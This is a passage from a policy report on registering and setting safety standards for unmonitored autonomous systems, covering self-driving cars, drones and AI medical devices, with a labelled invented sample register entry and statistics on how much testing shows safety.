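"User-in-charge" and "no-user-in-charge" are therefore too coarse to describe what people do. Two robotaxis could have the same label even if one needs help every ten minutes and the other once a month. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* is more informative because it lists who has authority to decide and what kind of oversight applies at each level of autonomy. At its advisory level, the clinician approves or rejects each output before anyone acts on it. A register could list the same two things, plus what remote staff may do and how often someone audits the results.

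### The responsible entity and the public entry

Under section 6, the responsible entity must be in place "at all times", and it has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. According to the Law Commissions, the entity could be the car maker, the software developer or a joint venture between them.

A vehicle with no user-in-charge may have an operator separate from its responsible entity. The operator should move a robotaxi that breaks down outside a fire station, but the responsible entity has to correct the design if every car of that design keeps stopping outside fire stations. The public needs to know about both companies, but the 2024 Act does not require their separate registers to refer to each other.

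Section 10 has a larger gap. It does not expressly require the register to show the features, the operating conditions or the human role, although the authorisation itself must contain all three. The minister could publish every authorisation in full, but a bare list of approvals and company names would arguably comply too. A driver who found her car on such a list would not know whether she could stop watching the road in heavy rain.

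### Drones

Drone regulators mostly approve an operator to carry out a particular operation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) sets the limits of three risk categories, from lowest to highest:

- **Open:** The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 metres of the ground and, with a few exceptions, remain in the pilot's sight.
- **Specific:** The flight breaks one of the open category's limits, so the operator usually needs an operational authorisation from the country where it is registered.
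- **Certified:** The flight passes over crowds, carries people or carries dangerous goods that could seriously endanger others in an accident. The authority certifies both the drone and the operator, and may also require a licensed pilot. It can move other flights into this category if it cannot otherwise control the risk.

Some operators in the specific category do not need to apply for authorisation. *Understanding the 'specific' category*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that an operator only has to submit a declaration if the flight fits a standard scenario and the drone is suitable. Operators with a special certificate can also have the right to approve their own flights.

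Each authorisation must name the operator and state the limits on the operation, the drone's technical features, the permitted locations and the safety measures the operator must apply. It must also set out the skills required of the pilot and the events the operator must report. Section 10 of the British Act does not expressly require this much in its register. The Romanian CAA's *Form for application for an operational authorisation SORA 2.5* adds practical details that a register could copy, including a named contact with a telephone number, the start and end dates, and the edition of the risk assessment.

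EU drone law defines an "autonomous operation" as one in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene. A drone that nobody is watching is therefore not autonomous under the EU rule if a pilot could take over when an alarm sounded, although a car with the same arrangement could be autonomous under the British rule. A register that covers several industries would need its own definition of autonomy.

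In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates small drones under rules called Part 107. Operators can ask it to waive some of these rules, and the FAA's archived page *What is a Waiver?* lists among them the rule that the pilot must keep the drone in sight and the rule against one pilot flying several drones at once. The FAA's public table, *Part 107 Waivers Issued*, gives each waiver's issue and expiry dates, the company, the responsible person and the rule waived. It has no column for the drone or its software, so a reader can learn that a company may fly beyond the pilot's sight but not which aircraft it may use.

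In August 2025, the FAA proposed replacing waivers for such flights with permanent rules, called Part 108. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the FAA would still approve the operator. Lower-risk operators would need a permit. Those with larger fleets, or with heavier or faster drones, would need a certificate, which involves a more thorough review and a safety management system. Every operator would also need approval for the area where it flies, and would have to give the area's boundaries and the approximate number of daily flights. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds and would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. Instead, manufacturers would test them against industry standards.

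These flights might still be monitored under Part 108. Certificated operators would need "flight coordinators" to oversee flights directly and intervene if necessary. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems rather than pilot the drones by hand. If they watch the flights in order to step in, the drones would be highly automated but still monitored in the sense of the British 2024 Act. Existing operators complained that the proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight without giving current holders a clear way to move to Part 108.

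Part 108 was still not final in early December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which checks regulations for the White House, had been reviewing the final version since 10 July. The legal deadline was 7 December. One dispute was over a proposal that some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position should give way to drones. The FAA had reopened public comments on this in January.

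### What researchers could not learn from the device lists

The FDA did not design its list of AI-enabled medical devices to show autonomy, and the entries contain too little information for a register of systems approved to operate without human monitoring. The list is also incomplete, and the agency compiles it mainly by searching public summaries and product classifications for AI-related terms.

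*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed all 1,614 entries with decisions up to June 2026. Each entry has six fields, including the FDA's review panel and a product code for the type of device. These were enough to show that annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, that radiology accounted for 76.2% of entries, and that 96.2% took the 510(k) route.

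The fields were not enough to show what a device is for, how well it works or whether its maker has recalled it. Even counting devices was difficult because a new version can get its own entry. Alshahrani estimated that the 1,614 entries represented about 1,195 different devices. The company Aidoc had 35 entries for six product names. Only two device names mentioned a pre-approved change plan, but names are a poor guide to how many devices have one. About a quarter of the entries were for imaging systems such as scanners and ultrasound machines, where users may not easily notice the AI.

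Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), first published a similar list in September 2025. In *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026) compared it with the FDA's list, as both stood on 5 January 2026. They found 1,357 American listings and 125 Australian ones, and matched 71 of the Australian ones to a product on the FDA's list. In 56 of those cases, the FDA had listed the product first.

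The two totals measure different things. An American listing records one regulatory decision, while an Australian one records a "kind of medical device" that may include several models. After Rowe and colleagues merged repeat listings, 1,063 American and 123 Australian product groups remained. The FDA's list also omits many low-risk devices because they are exempt from the reviews that feed it, whereas a fifth of the Australian listings were low-risk.

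The researchers had to consult other databases, and sometimes the makers' own material, to find out what the devices did. Two researchers independently sorted all 1,482 listings into five groups by function and agreed on 96.3%. The largest group, interpretation of images and signals, had 57.5% of the American listings and 38.4% of the Australian ones. But this group would include both software that marks a scan for a radiologist and software that gives a patient a result with no clinician involved. Risk class does not separate these two kinds of software either, since 98.8% of the American listings were in the same class. Neither study includes a count of the devices that work without a clinician, and nobody could count them from the lists alone.

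Evidence is often missing as well. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Sample sizes were reported for 46.7% of them, study locations for 18.4%, and the demographics of the people studied for 4.5%. A hospital with many elderly patients usually could not tell whether a device had been tested on elderly people.

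Alshahrani suggests that public registries should have structured fields for intended use, AI function, type of evidence and change plans. A register of unmonitored systems would also need fields for the human role and the operating conditions.

### A sample entry

The entry below is for an invented eye-screening system. All the names, numbers and dates are made up.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
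| Entry and status | UM-0042, active |
| System | RetinaSort, software version 4.2.1, used with the Exemplar F20 camera |
| Unit approved | This software version on this camera model, in any clinic that meets the conditions below |
| Responsible entity | Exemplar Retinal Ltd, Leeds |
| Approved task | Checks photographs of both eyes for diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist's attention. Tells the patient either to see a specialist or to return in 12 months |
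| Operating conditions | Adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, in GP surgeries and diabetes clinics. A trained assistant takes the photographs |
| Human involvement | No clinician checks the result before the patient receives it. The assistant can retake a photograph but cannot change the result. Company engineers are on call during clinic hours. An eye specialist audits 100 random cases a month |
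| Exclusions | Patients who are pregnant, have had laser treatment on either eye, or have eye pain or sudden loss of vision. The system does not look for glaucoma or other eye diseases |
| If the system cannot decide | After two unusable photographs of the same eye, it gives no result and the clinic refers the patient to a specialist |
| Evidence summary | Version 4.2.1 was tested on 2,000 patients at 12 clinics, and 100 had no usable photographs. Three specialists found disease in 190 of the other 1,900. The system detected 171 of these (90%; 95% confidence interval 85–94%) and missed 19. It correctly cleared 1,539 of the 1,710 patients without disease (90%). Only 40 patients were over 80, too few to judge accuracy in that group |
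| Full evidence | Safety case SC-118, edition 3, held by the regulator |
| Software updates | This entry does not cover any other version, and there is no pre-approved change plan |
| Status history | 2 March 2026: approved. 15 June 2026: suspended after three clinics reported blurred photographs from a faulty batch of cameras. 6 July 2026: suspension lifted after the company replaced the cameras |
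| Contact for reports | Regulator's incident desk, 0113 496 0142, at any hour. Patients with new symptoms should contact a doctor first |
| Next review | 2 March 2027 |

The exclusions matter to patients as well as clinics, because someone who receives a clear result may assume that their eyes are healthy when the system has checked for only one disease. The evidence summary gives numbers of patients because "90% accurate" would leave out the 19 missed cases and the 100 people who got no result. The status history still shows the suspension after it has ended, so that a clinic that used one of the faulty cameras in early June knows to check its results from then.

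### What companies may keep confidential

A company can fairly ask the regulator not to publish its source code, trained model or supplier contracts. Patient records must stay private. The regulator should also keep its test images secret, because a company that had seen them could tune its software to pass, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. Details of a security weakness can stay confidential until the company has fixed it, but if the weakness makes the system unsafe in some clinics, the entry should immediately show that its use there is restricted.

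EU drone authorisations must refer to the operator's risk assessment but need not reproduce it. This is a sensible way to handle long technical documents, and the sample entry treats the safety case the same way. Readers can see which edition the regulator relied on, and a court or an investigator can ask for a copy.

Customer lists are a harder case. A company may not want competitors to see which clinics have bought its product, but patients need to know when a machine is screening them without a clinician. The regulator could leave the clinics out of the public entry and require each one to display the entry number where patients will see it.

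Companies should not be able to withhold the software version, operating conditions, human role, exclusions, main results or status history. People need this information to use the system safely. For example, a clinic needs to know if the system performs poorly for a group of patients it serves. If the regulator agrees to withhold something, the entry should show that it was withheld, so that nobody takes a blank field to mean that the system has no exclusions.

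## Choosing the safety standard

After deciding what an entry covers, a regulator has to decide how safe the system must be. Britain plans to compare self-driving cars with careful and competent human drivers. The maker of the eye-screening software IDx-DR tested it against accuracy targets set before the trial began. European drone regulators start from a maximum acceptable death rate and work out which precautions will keep a flight below it.

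### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the 2024 Act, the statement of safety principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. In the draft statement in its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, the Department for Transport chose the lowest level the Act allows, which is equal to a careful and competent driver. That is still safer than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

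The draft does not define "careful and competent". It has ten principles instead, and the minister must have "particular regard" to them when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. In shortened form, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
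5. behave predictably and signal its intentions
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk in a collision
8. respond safely to the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the territory where it operates

The tenth principle also covers the evidence a company uses to compare its vehicle with human drivers. The data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. For example, a company with a good record in Phoenix would have to explain why that record is relevant to driving in Leeds.

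The principles have no pass marks, and the draft has no rule for a car that does well on nine and badly on the tenth. But most of them describe behaviour an examiner could look for on a drive. Britain's driving test agency has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. They designed it for commercial pilot schemes, and the department expects it to help with authorisation too. The Dutch vehicle authority is working on a similar assessment for automated lane keeping. Its "careful and competent driver" is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, a much higher standard than holding a licence.

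Some people wanted a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department decided against this for now. British trials will be too small for some years to show whether a fleet has met such a target. A human collision rate for comparison is also hard to choose, because crash rates differ between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures also arrive too late, since the minister must decide before the vehicles are in wide use. The trade association techUK added that no single metric would work for every vehicle in all operating conditions.

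The argument about timing is the weakest of these, because a target doesn't have to count crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a European Commission paper on warning signs such as following too closely. The research used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A regulator could collect such data during a trial, but it would still need to show that fleets with fewer of these warning signs go on to have fewer crashes.

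### Should the bar be higher?

In 2022 the Law Commissions reported on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed. When the previous government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

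People who want a higher standard point out that "careful and competent" is not especially demanding even for a human, and that computers don't get tired or distracted. The consultation also cites research by DG Cities, a consultancy, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support for the technology. In later research for the department, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues ran six public workshops and found moderate support for the careful and competent benchmark. Participants liked it more once they understood that it was above the average driver's standard, though many found the phrase ambiguous.

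The department replied that a higher standard would delay the safety benefits and go beyond the international rules. It also said that nobody had defined such a standard. When it asked what characterises a better-than-careful driver, many of the answers were the same as those given for a careful driver.

There is good reason to reject a vague demand for "higher" safety, but a specific demand would be easy to write. The Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 23 metres at 30 mph, and the car covers 9 of those metres before the driver reacts. A computer can react much faster, so the minister could require a self-driving car to stop from that speed within 18 metres in good conditions, which an engineer could test in an afternoon.

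The draft also doesn't cover how a car hands control back to the person inside, which the department plans to address in other rules. A car could therefore satisfy all ten principles and still give its user a confusing warning. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, raises a similar concern about the international rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It argues that a car's ability to drive does not guarantee that an ordinary driver will know how to use the system safely.

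The UK government's consultation on self-driving vehicle safety closed on 9 September 2026, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The government does not appear to have published the outcome by early December.

### The safety case in the UN regulation

The UN regulation on automated driving systems uses nearly the same benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver". Its main contribution is a method for showing that a system meets that benchmark.

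Governments voted for the regulation, now numbered 185, on 24 June 2026, but it is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the membership at 62, so it would take 13 objections. The countries that took part in the June vote were unanimous, so the regulation will probably take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an effective date about a month after the vote, which conflicts with the treaty notice.

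Governments adopted a matching text under a separate 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes that text as a non-binding template. Each country decides whether to turn it into domestic law.

Both texts require a maker to have a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. These might cover who can approve a software release, or what engineers do when a supplier changes a sensor. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the system must undergo regular independent audits, internal and external.

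The maker also writes a safety case. Suppose it claims that its car will not hit pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. It might argue that the car slows down whenever something blocks its view, so that it can always stop within the distance it can see. The evidence could include thousands of simulated streets, some track tests with dummies, and recordings from public roads. The maker would also have to show that its simulator predicts braking accurately, because otherwise the simulations would prove very little. The authority can ask for a demonstration or more tests. Once the car is on sale, the maker has to monitor it, report safety problems and update its hazard analysis with what it learns.

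According to Sidley, the text has no numerical performance requirements. One requirement, for example, is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". This flexibility suits a technology that companies build in very different ways, but it also lets each maker choose how to measure its own system. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let a maker compare its system with a reference driver, a set of good driving behaviours, or both, without treating either method as better. Two cars could therefore both count as "competent and careful" on different measures that nobody has compared.

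Much depends on the authority that reviews the safety case. In a September 2026 paper, British officials identified requirements in the regulation that had no assessment instructions, and assessment instructions that matched no requirement. A weak review in one country could affect roads in many others, since they would accept its approval.

### Accuracy fixed before the trial

Numerical targets suit medical devices better, because a device like IDx-DR answers the same narrow question thousands of times and experts can check its answers. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic eye disease that is more than mild and therefore needs a specialist's attention. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led to its approval. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the device.

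The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease at ten primary care clinics in the United States. After four hours of training, existing clinic staff took four photographs of each patient's eyes, and the software gave a result. The company had locked the software before the trial so that it could not be adjusted during it.

For comparison, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same patients' eyes, along with scans that show swelling in the retina, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. Because the reading centre had better images than the software, the test was harder than one in which experts grade the software's own photographs. A nearly identical version of the software had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory study that used the easier method.

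The company had discussed its targets with the FDA in advance. The main results cover the 819 patients who had both a result from the software and a grade from the reading centre.

| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity: share of patients with the disease whom the software detected | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity: share of patients without the disease whom it cleared | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

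The software detected 173 of the 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The percentages in the table differ slightly because they come from a statistical model. The whole confidence interval for specificity is above the target, but the interval for sensitivity extends below the target of 85%, so the trial did not rule out a true sensitivity slightly under it. A regulator that sets a target should say whether the best estimate or the whole interval has to exceed it.

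Another 40 patients had no completed grade from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all of them, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%.

A target of 85% allows the software to miss up to 15 in every 100 people with the disease. Ophthalmologists examining eyes directly missed more than that in earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, detecting only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Abràmoff and colleagues also note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. If 100 people have the disease and only 50 of them see a specialist, even a perfect specialist would find only 50 cases. Software that screens all 100 at their usual clinic would find about 87.

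An accuracy target means little unless the regulator specifies the reference standard. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a Dutch study in which the sensitivity of IDx-DR ranged from 79% to 91%, depending on the grading system. The choice of grading system could therefore determine whether the same software met an 85% target.

### Rules for later devices

The FDA's 2018 decision on IDx-DR set special controls for every later device of the same type. Makers must test accuracy under the expected conditions of use, report confidence intervals, and measure how much results vary between users and cameras. They need a training programme for the people who take the photographs and evidence of how well it works. They must also plan for cybersecurity problems and component failures. The label must warn clinics not to use the device to screen for other diseases, and explain that patients still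 need follow-up care.

None of these controls sets a minimum accuracy. The 85% target applied to one trial, and the FDA judges each later device on its own evidence and compares it with a device already on the market. This lets the agency account for different uses, but a patient cannot assume that every device in the category has passed the same test.

The FDA cleared a second autonomous eye-screening system, EyeArt, in 2020, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives the maker's reported figures as 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity. EyeArt may therefore miss fewer patients than IDx-DR but wrongly refer slightly more, though the figures come from different trials. The FDA cleared a third system, AEYE-DS, in 2022. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues,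 2026), by a team led by the system's maker, describes three trials with more than 1,200 patients.

IDx-DR is also on the European market, as is ChestLink, an autonomous device that reads chest X-rays. Its Lithuanian maker, Oxipit, received European certification for it in 2022. If ChestLink classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, it writes the final report and no radiologist looks at the image. Radiologists read all the others.

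Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 28%. A specificity of 28% would be far too low for IDx-DR, because it would send most healthy patients to a specialist. For ChestLink, it only means that radiologists keep most of their existing work.

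The consequences of a missed case also differ. ChestLink replaces a radiologist who would otherwise have read the X-ray, while many patients screened with IDx-DR would not have had an eye examination otherwise. A regulator should therefore set accuracy targets for each use, considering what would happen to the patient without the device.

### A maximum rate of harm

Drone regulators can quantify harm more directly, because the danger a falling drone poses to people is fairly predictable. The example below uses version 2.5 of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities.

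Suppose a company wants to carry blood samples between two rural hospitals by drone. The drone has a wingspan of 2.5 metres and a top speed of 30 metres per second. It will fly about 100 metres above the ground, out of the pilot's sight and away from airports. The most densely populated part of the route has 150 people per square kilometre.

| Step | This flight | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground risk before precautions | Drone up to 3 metres across, over fewer than 500 people per square kilometre | Class 5 |
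| Ground risk after precautions | A parachute that prevents about 90% of the harm from a crash | Class 4 |
| Air risk | Low flight over countryside in uncontrolled airspace | Class b, on a scale from a (lowest) to d |
| Assurance level | Ground class 4 combined with air class b | Level III, on a scale from I to VI |

At level III, the company has to meet safety objectives on matters such as maintenance, crew training and what to do if the radio link fails. SORA has 17 of these objectives. The company can declare that it meets some of them, but for others it has to supply test results or other evidence, and for the most demanding an independent body has to check compliance. The company must also be able to detect and avoid other aircraft, and show that the drone will not stray into a more crowded area nearby.

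Small changes to the plan can raise the level. Without the parachute, the ground risk stays at class 5 and the flight needs level IV. The flight also needs level IV if the route crosses a town at the same height, because the air risk rises to class c. In the European Union, level IV normally means that EASA verifies the drone's design, which takes much more time and money.

The method aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. Each ground class carries roughly ten times the risk of the class below, and each assurance level allows loss of control of the drone a tenth as often as the level below. Loss of control should happen no more than once in 1,000 flight hours at level III, and no more than once in 10,000 at level IV.

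As a rough calculation, suppose a crash would kill anyone within an area of 65 square metres. At 150 people per square kilometre, that area contains about 0.01 people on average (150 × 65 ÷ 1,000,000). If the drone lost control once in 10,000 hours, it would kill about one person per million hours (0.01 ÷ 10,000). The parachute prevents nine in ten of those deaths, so the drone can lose control ten times as often and still meet the target.

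An advantage of setting a target rate is that anyone can see what level of risk the regulator has accepted. However, the company usually has to prove only that it has met the objectives, not that its drone meets the rate. The regulator relies on expert judgement that drones meeting the objectives will be safe enough. The target also limits the rate of deaths rather than the total, so if drones fly five million hours a year at exactly the target rate, they will kill about five people a year even though every flight complied.

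### Errors that can pass all of these standards

A good average can hide rare but severe errors. IDx-DR's sensitivity target gives the same weight to a moderate case and to one that could soon cause blindness. In the trial, the software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. With so few patients, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 86.2% to 99.9%, so the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. The software also missed 3 of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

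A regulator can set a separate limit for the worst errors. British driving examiners already do this by failing a learner for one dangerous fault, even if the learner did everything else well. The draft safety principles for automated vehicles have no such rule. SORA, a risk assessment method for drones, has a similar weakness, since one crash that kills ten people counts the same under its target as ten crashes that each kill one.

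Harm can also fall more heavily on some groups than others. The sixth British principle addresses this, but it will help pedestrians and cyclists only if the tests include enough of them. When the EU was drafting *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), its existing rule for approving fully automated vehicles, the European Transport Safety Council objected that the tests dealt mainly with other vehicles. The rule covered driving in towns, where there are many pedestrians.

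In medicine, the people a device serves worst may not appear in its accuracy figures. IDx-DR gave no result for 33 patients in the American trial because their photographs were too poor, and sensitivity and specificity exclude such patients. The problem was much larger at a German diabetes hospital that Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) studied in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*. Of 875 patients, 92 had no usable set of photographs and the software could not analyse those of another 228, so more than a third got no result. Patients who got a result were 46 years old on average, compared with 61 for those whose photographs the software could not analyse and 64 for those without a usable set.

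The German hospital did not use drops to widen patients' pupils or allow staff to retake photographs that the software had rejected. In the American trial, almost a quarter of patients needed the drops. The German figures therefore partly reflect how the hospital used the device. A regulator could set a minimum share of patients in each age group who must get a result, and make the drops an operating condition if the device depends on them.

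SORA measures how many people live under a flight but not how often the same people are exposed. If the blood-sample drone flies forty times a day, the residents along its route bear nearly all the risk, while the patients who benefit may live elsewhere.

Comparisons with humans are least useful for failures that no human would make. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The person in the driver's seat, who was supposed to be monitoring the car, was watching a video on her phone.

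A normal driving test would probably not reveal a fault like this. Examiners can judge a person from a short drive because they know a lot about how people see and think. If a learner notices a pedestrian, the examiner can assume the learner will also recognise a pedestrian with a bicycle. That assumption isn't safe for software, so software tests need to include odd combinations that would not trouble a human.

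The problem may get harder as more companies use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to deciding what to do. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns with the UN working group on automated driving in October 2026 that people have limited insight into how such a model makes decisions, that failures can be difficult to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. A maker of such a car might show that it slows down beside parked vans in every test but be unable to explain why, which would leave a gap in the safety case's argument.

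Because its task is so narrow, medical software can fail in ways a specialist would not. In the trial of IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic eye disease, the software did not flag 13 patients with other changes in the retina, some of which can be early signs of age-related disease, or another 6 with a possible sign of glaucoma. An eye specialist checking for diabetic disease might well have noticed these. The software was not built to find them, so these cases do not count as errors in its accuracy figures.

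## Working out how much evidence is needed

Once a regulator has chosen a safety standard, it has to decide how much testing would show that a system meets it. A system that fails rarely can pass a long series of tests by luck, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### The rule of three

Suppose a delivery robot crosses roads 300 times in a trial without making a dangerous mistake. If it really fails once in 1,000 crossings, the chance of a clean trial is 74%. If it fails once in 10, a clean trial is practically impossible. At some failure rate in between, the chance is exactly 5%. Statisticians call that rate the 95% upper confidence bound and treat any higher rate as ruled out.

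If each trial has a probability p of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For the robot, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The robot may be much safer than that, but 300 crossings are too few to show it. The IDx-DR trial had the same problem, because only 38 of its patients had photographs that showed sight-threatening disease. Even if the software had flagged all 38, its true miss rate could have been almost 8%.

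If the system fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the robot would need about 470 crossings to reach the same 1% bound. The calculation also assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that the trials resemble real use.

### Why road deaths take so long to measure

In the first half of 2026, 1.02 people died on American roads for every 100 million vehicle miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 294 million miles without a death to show that it was no more dangerous. *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates* gives a lower rate of 4.6 deaths per billion vehicle miles for the year to June 2025, so a fleet there would need to cover about 650 million miles without a death.

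The argument comes from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016). They used the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the distance they found necessary as 275 million miles without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

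Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 294 million miles without a death. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive if there were deaths, treating each death as a separate event.

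| Deaths in the fleet's miles | Miles needed to show parity with the US rate | Fleet's recorded deaths per 100 million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 294 million | 0 |
| 1 | 465 million | 0.22 |
| 2 | 617 million | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1.03 billion | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.66 billion | 0.60 |

A fleet has to look much safer than human drivers before anyone can be confident that it is no worse. If the real difference is small, the distance needed to show it becomes impractical. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, at the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44, and chance could explain a gap that size.

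*Automated Driving System Safety* objects that RAND and others used the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The error is small at 44 deaths, where the normal distribution gives an upper bound of about 55 and an exact calculation gives about 57. The objection does not apply to the 275 million figure, which RAND calculated with the binomial distribution.

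### Counting injuries instead

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so fewer miles are needed to compare a fleet's injury rate with that of human drivers. In Britain, 88 people are killed or seriously injured per billion vehicle miles, and casualties of all kinds total 373. A fleet would need about 34 million miles without a serious casualty to show parity, or about 8 million without any casualties. For the United States, RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013 implies about 4 million miles without an injury.

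No large fleet of self-driving vehicles will avoid every injury, so in practice researchers compare the fleet's number of crashes with the number they would expect from human drivers. Insurance claims are useful for the same comparison, and they include damage that drivers never report to the police.

Using injury figures as a shortcut assumes that a fleet with fewer injuries will also have fewer deaths. That is plausible if the software brakes earlier than human drivers and eliminates drunk driving. But software could avoid thousands of minor collisions and still have a rare fault at high speed, so injury figures cannot fully replace figures on deaths.

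### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest published record of driving with nobody at the wheel. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in each kind of crash and the number of crashes avoided, and the approximate counts below are calculated from these figures. The intervals are also approximate, because they treat the human crash rate as exactly known.

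| Crashes involving | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. The figures count every crash, whoever was at fault. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and made up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

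Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 2.8 deaths over the same distance, so even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 294 million miles needed.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Using the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, its researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, which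 is very close to Waymo's own figure.

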